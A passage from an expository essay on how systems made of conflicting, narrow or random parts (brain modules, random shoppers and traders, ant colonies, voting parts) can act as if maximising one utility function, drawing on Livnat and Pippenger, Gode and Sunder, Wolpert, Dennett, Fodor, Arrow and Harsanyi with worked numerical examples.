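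The model is nevertheless a clear proof that competing parts can jointly have one objective. None of the primitives has this objective or needs one. It comes from the modeller, who supplies the reference description. The objective also includes a bonus for spreading control, so an observer who recovered it exactly would find something slightly different from the task's costs and rewards.

### Why a single purpose can produce conflicting parts

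The parts of Rossi and colleagues' circuit reach a shared optimum by competing. In people and animals, internal conflict often looks more like a struggle between parts that favour different outcomes. This is an evolutionary puzzle, because an animal whose parts all worked together for its survival ought to do better than one whose parts obstruct each other.

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, showed mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain what they call "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. Natural selection on the whole animal can therefore be enough to produce internal conflict. It need not favour the parts separately, as it would if each part could reproduce at the expense of the others.

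An example small enough to check by hand shows how a circuit of competing parts can act as if it had one goal. Each morning an animal either forages or stays home. The amount of food outside, $f$, and the level of danger, $d$, can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The pay-off is $f - d$ for foraging and 0 for staying home. A designer who wanted the highest average pay-off and faced no limits would build an animal that forages whenever $f$ is greater than $d$. This is true in six combinations, and their pay-offs add up to 10, so the average over all 16 is 10/16.

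Now suppose one part senses food and another senses danger. Each can send a single bit, meaning a yes or a no, to a third part that controls the legs. The third part receives one of only four possible messages, so it has to sort 16 situations into four groups and treat every situation in a group alike. Checking all the ways of dividing up the food and danger levels, and all the ways of responding to the messages, shows that the best possible average is 9/16. One design that achieves it forages when $f$ is at least 1 and $d$ is at most 1. The table gives the pay-off from foraging in each situation, in bold where this animal forages:

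| | $d = 0$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 0$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| $f = 1$ | **1** | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| $f = 2$ | **2** | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| $f = 3$ | **3** | **2** | 1 | 0 |

The food part sends a yes whenever there is any food, however dangerous it is outside. An observer who recorded only this part would describe it as a sub-agent that cares only about food. The danger part sends a no whenever danger is 2 or 3, however much food there is, so it looks like a sub-agent that cares only about safety. The two parts push in opposite directions in eight of the 16 situations. In six of these there is food but the danger part blocks the trip, and in the other two it is safe outside but there is no food.

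Yet each part does the best it can for the designer's goal. The food part's signal makes a difference only when the danger part allows foraging, and on those mornings danger is 0 or 1, with an average of 1/2. Foraging then yields $f - 1/2$ on average, so the food part should send a yes whenever there is any food. The danger part's signal makes a difference only when there is some food, and the average amount on those mornings is 2. Foraging then yields $2 - d$ on average, so the danger part should allow it at a danger of 0 or 1 and block it at 3. At 2 the average is zero, so a design that allows foraging there does equally well. Each part looks selfish because it acts on the shared goal averaged over everything it can't sense.

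### The mistake and the inferred utility function

The limited animal loses out only when food is 3 and danger is 2. Foraging would gain it 1, but it stays home. Its senses register everything it needs to choose correctly, but the two bits can't carry that information to the part that acts. It makes the same error every time this situation comes up.

Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, studied errors of this kind, which they call systematic mistakes. A given organism makes these mistakes repeatably and predictably, and they do not come from uncertainty or missing information. Livnat and Pippenger modelled networks of many components, analogous to neurons in a brain, and limited how complex the networks' computation could be. They found that, for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits, the best possible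 decision-maker within those limits makes systematic mistakes.

A rough count makes this result less surprising. Suppose an animal receives 20 yes-or-no inputs and has two possible actions. It can meet $2^{20}$ situations, or about a million, and a task specifies the right action in each, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible tasks. Suppose also that its circuit has 1,000 parts, each of which combines two signals into one. There are fewer than $2^{24}$ ways to choose what a part does and where its two signals come from, so there are fewer than $2^{24{,}000}$ such circuits. Each circuit solves exactly one task perfectly, so nearly all tasks have no perfect circuit of this size. On those tasks, even the best circuit picks the wrong action in at least one situation, and because its wiring is fixed, it does so every time that situation occurs.

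"Almost all" here counts every possible task equally, and most of them are arbitrary lists of situations and actions with no pattern, whereas the tasks that animals face tend to have one. Checking whether food exceeds danger, for example, takes only a handful of parts, even when both quantities have many levels. So the theorem doesn't show that any particular animal must make systematic mistakes at any particular task. Livnat and Pippenger draw the more modest conclusion that violations of rationality in humans and animals are consistent with natural selection.

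A systematic mistake misleads an observer more than a random one would. Someone who watches the limited animal in all 16 situations will find no inconsistency. Every choice is between one kind of trip and staying home, so the choices can't form a cycle, and some utility function must fit them. One such function gives any amount of food above zero a value of 1, subtracts 1/2 for a danger of 0 or 1 and 2 for a danger of 2 or 3, and gives staying home a value of 0. Under this function, the animal is indifferent between one unit of food and three, and no amount of food makes up for high danger.

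The designer's function is different because it trades food against danger one for one. No function that trades them at a fixed rate fits the animal's choices, unless it treats all options as equally good. The animal forages when food and danger are both 1, so a unit of food would have to be worth at least as much as a unit of danger. Three units of food would then outweigh two of danger, but the animal stays home in that case. The animal acts as if it were maximising a function that nobody designed it to serve, and its choices alone don't show whether it undervalues large amounts of food or whether one part merely can't communicate those amounts to another.

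A slightly better channel removes the mistake. If the food part can send three signals, for no food, some food (1 or 2) and plenty (3), the third part can keep the animal home at the first, follow the danger part at the second and send it out to forage regardless of danger at the third. This achieves the full 10/16. The danger part behaves exactly as before, but plenty of food can now override its no, which was previously a veto. An observer would notice that the animal had started to care about the difference between some food and plenty, although the designer's goal had not changed.

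The goal a part appears to have can depend on the system's habitat as well as on the system's purpose. Suppose there is always at least one unit of food, so that 12 combinations remain, and each part is again limited to one bit. The old rule now earns 9/12. The designer can raise this to 10/12, as much as an unlimited animal could earn, by having the food part signal only when food is 3 and having the animal forage when it receives that signal or when danger is at most 1. In the first habitat, where food can be absent, this new rule would only have tied with the old one, at 9/16. So a food part that reports whether there is any food belongs to one of the best designs in the first habitat, but it is useless in the second, where it would always send a yes.

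In both habitats the division of labour was fixed in advance, with one part for food and one for danger. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) instead derives the division by minimising one free energy for the whole system. Each unit, which could be an employee, a neuron or a processor, has a limited capacity to process information. The solution is the best available partition of the decision problem into regions, with each unit assigned to a region according to its capacity. The units therefore specialise under an objective that none of them has individually. An observer who studied a specialist only within its own region could easily mistake its limited competence for a narrow goal.

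### Competition for scarce resources

Some economists start from the conflict that Livnat and Pippenger derive. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) describes the brain as an organisation in which different systems handle different tasks. When someone performs several tasks at once, the systems compete for a limited supply of the energy their neurons need to fire. A coordinator divides this supply among them, but only the system responsible for a task has information about how much energy that task requires.

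If the coordinator granted every request, a system that served only its own task would have no incentive to limit its requests. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2013) found that the best arrangement gives each system with private information what it requests, up to a cap that falls as the other systems request more.

A simple rule of the same type shows why such caps work. Two systems share 10 units, and each gets what it asks for, up to a cap of 5 plus whatever the other leaves of its own 5. If one asks for 7 and the other for 2, both get what they asked for. If they ask for 7 and 6, each gets 5. A system can't raise its own cap by exaggerating, because the cap depends only on the other's request. Asking for what it needs gets it that amount, up to the cap, and no request can get it more than the cap.

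The simple rule that produces this honesty can allocate units poorly. If the first system's task were a matter of life and death and the second's were trivial, a coordinator who knew all the needs would give the first its full 7 units, but the rule gives it only 5. As with the foraging animal, the whole system achieves less than it could if information moved freely, and an observer might infer that it values the two tasks more equally than it does.

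It is less clear why a brain system should compete for its own task. An employee may exaggerate because she gains from a larger budget, but the visual system and the rest of the brain survive or die together. Livnat and Pippenger's result suggests that a part with limited information may serve the whole best by pushing only for its own task. However, such a part gains nothing by misleading the coordinator, so caps designed to prevent exaggeration might be unnecessary. In the foraging example, the single goal lies in how the designer set the thresholds, and no part needs to refer to it. Alonso and colleagues instead give the goal to the coordinator, which explains how the systems are coordinated but not how the coordinator itself came to act for the whole.

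### Conflict as a side effect of robustness

Conflicting parts may also persist because they protect an animal from damage. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two ways of connecting three modules. In the modular design, two advisory modules each recommend an action without communicating with each other. The third, called the motivational module, has its own reference action and carries out whichever recommendation is closer to that action. In the unitary design, all three modules are connected directly and produce one response together.

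Harmful mutations then accumulate over the generations. In the unitary design, every mutation affects behaviour, because every module influences every other. The modular design can absorb some mutations, because no single one can change what the animal does. Suppose the best action is 5 on some scale, and a mutation makes one adviser recommend 8. The other adviser still recommends 5, and the motivational module, whose reference is also 5, chooses it. If the mutation affects the motivational module instead, both advisers still recommend 5, so the module can only choose 5.

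Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment, a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run from any starting point, even if the design saves no energy. In much of this population the advisers disagree, but almost all the animals behave alike, so an observer who saw only their choices would see a single goal.

When the environment fluctuates, the unitary design has the advantage of responding more precisely to changes, but the modular design still does better if its own precision is above a critical level. Internal conflict also becomes useful in itself, because mutations leave different animals with different advice, so they don't all react the same way to a change that none of them can detect. Some will happen to do the right thing, which spreads the population's risk. A utility function that fits the population's average behaviour would then not describe any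 individual animal.

These results depend heavily on how the economists set up the comparison. They assume that every mutation in a unitary brain affects behaviour, which puts that design at a disadvantage. Much of the modular design's success also comes from having a spare adviser, so the model arguably demonstrates the value of backups more than the value of competition. Its advisers also lack the different goals that the food and danger parts seem to have, since without mutations both advisers would recommend the same action.

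*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* studies a case in which the parts do have different goals. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward, to build agents that had to keep several bodily variables within healthy limits. Some agents used a single learner for all the needs, while others were modular, with one sub-agent for each need. In simulations of changing environments, the modular agents met their overall needs much better. Here too, dividing one purpose into several narrower ones helped the whole, although the researchers created the separate goals by giving each sub-agent its own reward.

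### How far do these models apply to real brains?

The snail resembles the foraging animal with one-bit signals. Touch interrupts feeding through a dedicated neuron, much as the danger part blocks foraging, and nothing in the circuit that Pirger and colleagues traced signals how much food is at stake. If the resemblance is real, touch should interrupt feeding equally whether the sugar solution is strong or weak. A difference would show that information about food reaches the decision by some other route. The snail fits Bisin and Iantchev's model less well, because silencing a single neuron, PeD12, weakened the interruption, which suggests that this neuron has no full backup.

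The flies that Bodas and colleagues tested are more like the animal with three food signals. Hunger can override their avoidance of shock, so this avoidance is not a veto. Hunger changes how much the fly needs food, not how much food there is, but both affect how much a meal is worth to the fly.

Mice have a more complex order of priorities. In work from 2018, Nicholas Betley and his team found that acute pain suppresses appetite and the activity of hunger neurons, while chronic pain does not, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Hungry mice spent less time than others licking a paw that the researchers had inflamed with a chemical, but hunger made no difference to how mice reacted to brief pain from heat or pressure. This pattern fits a model in which the drives compete on a single scale, with acute pain above hunger and hunger above chronic pain. It fits equally well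 with a model in which fixed connections make acute pain inhibit hunger and hunger inhibit the response to chronic pain. Researchers could test which model is right by varying the strength of each drive. On a single scale, extreme hunger should eventually outweigh mild acute pain, whereas fixed connections would keep the same order at every strength.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows signs of the path dependence that strong mutual inhibition produces. In *Feast or forage?*, Orenstein reports that neuroscientists in Steven Flavell's laboratory at MIT found a circuit with just a few key neurons that determines whether a worm roams for food or stays to eat. The circuit combines several kinds of sensory information and sustains each behaviour for a long time, but can still switch when conditions change. Two parts that strongly inhibit each other would behave this way, since the active one would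 stay active after a small change in the other's bid but not after a large one.

It is much harder to show that a real conflict exists because it is the best arrangement under some limit. Livnat and Pippenger proved that an optimal system can contain conflicting parts, but a conflict in a real animal could instead be a defect or left over from its ancestry. The one-bit limit in the foraging example is also far tighter than any limit on a nervous system, because neurons can vary how fast they fire and many neurons can carry the same message. A researcher who can choose the limit after seeing the behaviour can make almost any mistake look optimal. The explanation becomes testable only if someone measures the limit separately, for instance by recording how much information the neurons between two parts can convey, and then predicts which mistakes the animal will make.

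The models also predict different results when an experimenter interferes. If the parts are limited specialists, widening the channel between them should remove particular mistakes, as a third food signal does for the foraging animal. If they draw on a shared supply under caps, making one task harder should impair a second task only if it is demanding, because an easy task needs less than its cap. If they are partly redundant advisers, disabling one should usually change nothing.

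## Do the parts need goals of their own?

Each part of the foraging animal seemed to push for either food or safety. But a system can be an as-if maximiser even if its parts choose at random.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker asked how much of the theory of demand would still hold if shoppers were irrational. Peck (2004) explains that Becker considered two kinds of irrational shopper. One tries to keep buying what he bought before, whatever happens to prices. The other picks at random from the bundles of goods that would use up her money.

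Suppose a random shopper has $m$ coins and that two goods cost $p_x$ and $p_y$ per unit. She spends a share $s$ of her money on the first good and the rest on the second, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She therefore buys $sm/p_x$ units of the first good and $(1-s)m/p_y$ of the second. Since the average share is 1/2, her average purchases are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{m}{2p_x}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{m}{2p_y}$$

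If the price of the first good doubles, average purchases of it halve without any shopper deciding to cut back, because the same share of a shopper's money buys less.

Now take a shopper who maximises the product of the two quantities. If she spends a share $s$ on the first good, the product is

$$xy = s(1-s)\,\frac{m^2}{p_x\,p_y}$$

This is largest when $s = 1/2$, so she always buys exactly what the random shoppers buy on average. Peck (2006) shows that the match doesn't require all shares to be equally likely. If the average share is any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, average purchases match those of a shopper who maximises $x^{\alpha}y^{1-\alpha}$, however the individual shares are spread around that average.

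A large crowd of random shoppers therefore has a representative agent, a single imagined maximiser whose choices would match the group's. When each shopper has 8 coins, the crowd buys an average of $(4,2)$ at prices $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ at prices $(2,1)$. These are the purchases of the consistent system in the earlier example, and they satisfy GARP, although one in nine shoppers makes choices that violate it. Even with 100 shoppers, the average purchase of the first good at prices $(1,2)$ will usually be within about a quarter of a unit of 4.

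The representative agent is a poor guide to how any member of the crowd is doing. At prices $(1,2)$, the quantities of the two goods in its bundle have a product of 8, while the average product for the random shoppers is only 5⅓ because many of their bundles are lopsided. The inferred utility function also implies a preference that no shopper has. If a new habit raised the average share spent on the first good to 70%, with each shopper still choosing at random, an observer would infer that the crowd had come to like that good more.

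Becker concluded that downward-sloping demand follows from "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well" (quoted in the economics newsletter Fresh Economic Thinking). This protects economists' predictions from the complaint that people are irrational. It also weakens the evidence for maximising, because a prediction that also holds for random shoppers can't show that anyone maximises. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that tested rational choice against Becker's random shopper, and argues that his model gives only weak support to as-if reasoning.

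Becker's shoppers also respond to prices that someone else has set. According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner objected in the same year that a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone takes prices as given, so at least some people must be acting purposefully.

### Traders who bid at random

Three decades later, in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) let random choosers set the prices as well. They used a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes one of these markets, which had six buyers, six sellers and a price range of 0 to 200 dollars. Each seller's program was given only that seller's cost for each unit, and it asked for a random price between the cost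 and 200 dollars. Each buyer's program was given only what a unit was worth to that buyer, and it bid a random amount between 0 and that value. The programs had no memory and did not learn.

Economists measure such a market by its efficiency. Each trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and efficiency is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible. Gode and Sunder ran five markets with human traders, with the programs just described, and with programs that ignored their own costs and values. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies:

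| Market | Random, losses allowed | Random, no losses | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Second | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Third | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Fifth | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders that could not make a loss did about as well as people in four markets and better in the fifth. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a software error that would explain this result.

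Repetition is part of the explanation. Suppose a unit costs a seller nothing and is worth 10 coins to a buyer, and each names a random price between 0 and 10. The bid will be at least as high as the asking price half the time, so a single attempt yields half the possible gain on average. With five attempts, the chance that they trade rises to 97%.

The rule that the highest bid wins also limits the damage when the wrong buyer gets the unit. Suppose a large crowd of other buyers joins in, and that the unit is worth $v$ coins to each of them, where $v$ is less than 10. With so many random bids between 0 and $v$, the highest will be very close to $v$. The first buyer will bid less than that with probability $v/10$, and the unit will then go to someone who values it $10 - v$ less. The expected loss is

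$$\frac{v}{10}\,(10 - v)$$

If $v$ is 1, a member of the crowd wins only 10% of the time, but each such win wastes 9 coins. If $v$ is 9, the crowd wins 90% of the time but wastes only 1 coin. The expected loss is 0.9 coins in both cases. It is greatest when $v$ is 5, at 2.5 coins, so the traders can expect at least 75% of the possible gain whatever the crowd's value is. Sunder reports the same lower limit, and says it rises to 81% when sellers also name random prices. The rule for choosing a winner makes costlier mistakes less likely, even though no trader weighs the chance of a mistake against its cost.

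But high efficiency doesn't guarantee the right price. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer has a value of 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between sellers should bring the price down to 50. But random sellers ask for anything above 50 and random buyers bid anything up to 100, so prices scatter between 50 and 100. Efficiency can still reach 100%, because every possible trade creates the same gain. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) reports that Gode and Sunder's original markets happened to have supply and demand curves that centred random prices on the equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten got much closer to human results by letting each trader adjust its profit margin as it observed which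 prices others accepted.

Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices don't converge even in the original type of market. In their simulations, the prices within a trading period had a median standard deviation of 8.53, against 1.70 for human traders. They also object that Gode and Sunder called the limit on bids a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's rules. A budget limits a buyer to the money she has. If she has 100 coins and wants something that is worth 60 to her, the market's rules don't stop her from bidding 90, and the organisers don't know what it is worth to her. The limit is therefore part of the trader, which refuses any trade that would leave it worse off. Without that refusal, efficiency fell as low as 48.8%.

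The critics seem to be right on this point. In a later summary, Sunder takes a similar view, saying that "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient" for an efficient market. Becker's shoppers remain the purer example of parts without goals.

The random traders' efficiency also depended on the auction's rules. In Gode and Sunder's version, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices, which gave everyone who had not yet traded another chance to name a price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated a similar market with 200 traders. Average efficiency was 91% with this rule, but only about 50% when old prices stayed in force and each trader could name only one price.

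An observer who saw only the totals would say that the random traders were maximising their combined gain, or nearly so. None of them has that total as a goal, and they divide it poorly. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that their individual profits were further from equilibrium levels than those of human traders.

### Ants that contradict themselves

Ants have preferences among nests, but a single ant's preferences can be inconsistent. When a *Temnothorax* colony's nest is damaged, scouts look for a new one and the colony moves together. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how Stephen Pratt and his student Susan Edwards tested whether colonies choose consistently. They built nest A with a dark interior, which ants like, and a large entrance, which they don't. Nest B had a small entrance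 but a bright interior. About half of the 26 colonies chose each nest.

The researchers then added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others. One decoy resembled nest B but was even brighter. Such decoys make honeybees, hummingbirds and people more likely to choose the option that the decoy resembles. If a chooser picks A over B without the decoy but B with it, no utility function over the nests can fit both choices, because A would need both a higher and a lower number than B. The decoys did not change the colonies' choices.

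Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same kind of choice to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants changed which of two nests they preferred depending on whether they had experienced a decoy, but the colonies again did not.

The time ants take to choose a nest suggests why decoys failed with colonies. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested two models of choice. In the first, the chooser compares its options directly, so choosing between two nests should take longer than accepting one. In the second, evidence for each nest builds up separately, and the first nest to reach a threshold is chosen. Two nests should then produce a faster decision, just as the winning time in a race tends to fall when more runners enter. Isolated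 ants took longer with two nests than with one, while colonies took less time. Neither model fitted all the data, but the difference helps to explain the decoys' failure, because a decoy can distort a comparison without changing how quickly evidence for another nest builds up.

Colonies can do this because each scout needs to know about only one nest. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports that a simple model reproduces colonies' decisions. In the model, each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it or rejects it and keeps looking. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) explains how yes-or-no responses can add up to a consistent ranking. If ten ants have acceptance thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, a nest of quality 7 gets seven acceptances and a nest of quality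 4 gets four, so the colony chooses the better nest.

Each of these ants, like Simon's house seller, only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable. But the number of ants that would accept a nest is a utility function for the colony, though no ant computes it. This function exists because the ants have different thresholds. If all ten had a threshold of 5, nests of quality 6 and 9 would tie. Yamamoto and Hasegawa found that thresholds do vary among workers of another species, *Myrmica kotokui*.

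Isolated ants seem to go wrong when they compare nests. Scouts in a colony seldom make such comparisons, so the colony avoids the mistake without having to correct it. These results therefore don't show that a group will correct whatever inconsistencies its members have. Sasaki and colleagues also point out that worker ants rarely decide alone in nature. When one nest was much better than the other, colonies chose the wrong one more often than isolated ants did, according to *Ants are just as clever (and stupid) as people* (2014), a blog post by one of Pratt's collaborators.

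Group decisions can also introduce inconsistencies. Recruited ants recruit others, so support for a nest builds on itself. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) uses a model to show that the best strength for this feedback depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback strength stays the same can therefore change its preferences when an extra option appears. The paper notes that slime moulds, which have no nervous system, change their preferences between foods in this way.

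### Parts with narrow goals

Other systems have parts with consistent but narrow goals. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), modular learners with one sub-agent for each bodily need did better than unified learners. They also coped well as the number of conflicting needs rose, and they explored their surroundings without being instructed to, whereas designers usually have to add exploration deliberately.

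The researchers attributed the modular learners' success partly to this exploration and partly to a more efficient way of representing the problem. For example, suppose there are four needs, each with ten possible levels. A table with an entry for every combination of levels has 10,000 entries, while four tables that each cover one need have 40 in total. The smaller tables leave out how the needs interact, but a learner can fill them much faster. The result concerns what the learning methods of the time could learn easily. A unified learner could in principle behave exactly as the modular one does, so the behaviour doesn't require separate goals.

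Narrow goals can also harm the whole. In a trading tournament in 1990, each entrant's prize depended on its program's profits. The winning program waited while others negotiated, then took the deal once a bid and an asking price were close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reports that when researchers let the more profitable programs become more numerous, the waiting program spread, and efficiency was low once it was in the majority. The program relies on other traders to negotiate, and few of them were left.

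*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) asks which private goals would avoid such outcomes. It looks for a private utility for each part that will lead the parts to raise the world utility, a function that rates the behaviour of the whole system. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) gives a condition called being factored. If one part changes its action while all the others stay the same, its private utility must rise exactly when the world utility rises.

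Herders who share a pasture can fail to meet this condition. Suppose there are nine herders, and each of the $k$ who use the pasture gets $10 - k$ coins. Their total income is $k(10-k)$, which is highest, at 25 coins, when five herders use it. If each herder cares only about her own income, all nine will use the pasture, because even the ninth gains a coin by joining. But when she joins, the total falls from 16 to 9. Her private utility rises while the world utility falls, so the system is not factored.

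Now suppose each herder instead cares about her own contribution, which is the total with her on the pasture minus the total without her:

$$k(10-k) - (k-1)\bigl(10-(k-1)\bigr) = 11 - 2k$$

The fifth herder adds 1 coin and a sixth would subtract 1, so exactly five herders use the pasture. One of the private utilities Wolpert studies has this form, and he named it the Wonderful Life utility.

A designer could also give every part the world utility as its goal, which satisfies the condition automatically. But in a large system, each part would find it hard to learn which of its actions help, because the other parts' actions also change the world utility. Subtracting what the world utility would have been without the part removes much of this noise. Wolpert reports that private utilities designed this way have produced world utilities up to orders of magnitude higher in many experiments.

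Even a factored system can settle on a poor outcome. Suppose two parts produce 10 units if both lift a box, 1 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither is lifting, a part that starts alone reduces output to 0, so they may stay at 1. Wolpert's condition ensures only that a system at equilibrium can't do better by changing just one part.

Wolpert and Tumer say that the world utility in a human economy is "something defined from the outside", such as average gross domestic product, and that an arrangement that raises one world utility will lower its opposite. For animals, natural selection could play the designer's role, as it does in Livnat and Pippenger's account of conflicting agents within one brain.

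### What does having a goal add?

Wolpert judges whether a part pursues a private utility by its behaviour, without assuming anything about what happens inside it. His mathematics can therefore apply to magnetic materials as well as economies. But if behaviour is enough, an observer can infer a utility function for almost any part, and it isn't obvious what we add by saying that the part has a goal.

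In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on them. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance, and distinguished it from working from a system's physics or from what its design is supposed to do. Most people use it to predict a chess computer, by assuming that it wants to win and asking which move would help. Dennett did not attribute beliefs and desires to everything that can be described in this way. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this gives us no prediction that we didn't already have.

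Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that wanting something requires an inner representation of it that helps cause the behaviour. On this view, two systems could behave identically even if only one has a goal. Ned Block had described a similar case in 1981, a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence.

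Suppose one of Gode and Sunder's random traders is buying a unit worth 60 coins to it, and the market starts to charge buyers a fee of 10 coins per purchase. A buyer with the goal of avoiding losses would stop bidding above 50. Gode and Sunder's program would still bid up to 60, and would lose money whenever it paid more than 50. As Gjerstad and Shachat point out, the program made no losing trades in the original market, but only because the programmers had set its upper limit at the point where losses began.

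Dennett and Fodor could agree that this buyer does not have the goal of avoiding losses, Dennett because attributing that goal to it would lead us to predict the wrong bids after the change, and Fodor because the program contains the number 60 but nothing that represents a loss. The test also resembles Jørgensen and colleagues' stricter standard for agents, which requires a part to respond well however the rest of the system works. The sub-agents in the modular learner come closer to meeting that standard, because each learns from its own reward and can adjust when its surroundings change. By the same standard, a goal can belong to several parts jointly, as in actor–critic learning.

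Dennett and Fodor would still disagree about a system that passed every such test by looking up its responses in a table. This disagreement matters less for real systems, because the tables would be impossibly large. A table covering every combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real part that responds well to a wide range of new situations must be using a more compact method than a lookup table. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about its inner workings, but it may not show whether they include anything Fodor would call a representation of a goal.

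Goals in the parts also affect how the whole responds to change. Suppose that shoppers with 8 coins each face prices of $(1,2)$. Shoppers who each maximise the product of the two quantities will buy $(4,2)$. Becker's random shoppers will buy the same amounts on average, so an observer who knows only the averages cannot tell the two crowds apart. Now suppose a shortage leads the shop to limit everyone to three units of the first good. The maximisers will buy all three and spend the rest on the second good, which gives them $(3, 2.5)$. The random shoppers will choose anything from zero to three units of the first good, so on average they will buy $(1.5, 3.25)$.

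## When do parts with different goals add up to one utility function?

Shoppers who choose at random can collectively act like a single utility maximiser, and so can ants that only sort nests into acceptable and unacceptable. But parts that each rank every option consistently can form a system with no consistent ranking.

### Majority votes and Arrow's theorem

Suppose that hunger, fear and curiosity are parts of one animal, and that they rank options A, B and C as follows:

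| Part | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | A | B | C |
| Fear | B | C | A |
| Curiosity | C | A | B |

Whenever the animal faces two options, it takes the one that most of its parts prefer. It takes A over B because hunger and curiosity prefer A, and B over C because hunger and fear prefer B. But it takes C over A because fear and curiosity prefer C. No utility function can fit this cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this paradox in 1785.

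If all three options are available at once, the order of the votes decides the outcome. An animal that compares A with B, and then the winner with C, ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with C and A, it ends up with B.

Three parts can rank three options in 216 ways, if we leave out ties, and only 12 of these produce such a cycle. Some kinds of disagreement never produce one. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as distances from the nest, and each part likes options less the further they lie from its favourite on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of such parts never produces a cycle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the cyclic rankings can't fit this pattern, however we arrange the options on the line. The pattern never makes the middle option any part's last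 choice, but in the cyclic rankings each of A, B and C is the last choice of one part.

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether a better rule than majority voting could always avoid cycles. He considered rules that turn the parts' rankings into a ranking for the whole, and set out conditions that a good rule might meet:

- It works for every combination of rankings that the parts could have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
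- If every part prefers one option to another, so does the whole.
- No part is a dictator, whose strict preferences the whole always shares.
- The whole's ranking of two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least three options and at least two parts.

Many practical rules break the last condition. Suppose each part gives 2 points to its favourite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and the whole ranks options by their totals. Because totals are numbers, this ranking can't form a cycle. If three parts rank A above B above C, and two parts rank B above A above C, then A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two parts then switch to ranking B above C above A, A falls to 6 points and the whole prefers B, even though no part has changed how it ranks A against B. Option C acts like the decoys that misled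 isolated ants, because its position helps B to beat A even though every part ranks it below B.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, so it may not rule out a utility function for a particular system. An animal's parts have one particular set of rankings, and if majority voting on those rankings doesn't produce a cycle, it gives the animal a utility function. The theorem matters more to a designer who must choose a rule before knowing how the parts will rank the options.

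Arrow also let the parts report only rankings, because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. If they can report how strongly they prefer each option, the animal's cycle can disappear. Suppose hunger values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, fear values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, and curiosity values them at 0.5, 0 and 1. The rankings are the same as before, but the totals are 1.5 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.5 for C, so the animal chooses B.

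### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding is only one way to combine numbers, and a system could instead multiply them or go by the least satisfied part. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which only a weighted sum will do. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists them:

- Each part's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
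- The whole's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every part considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the whole. If some part also strictly prefers it, the whole strictly prefers it.

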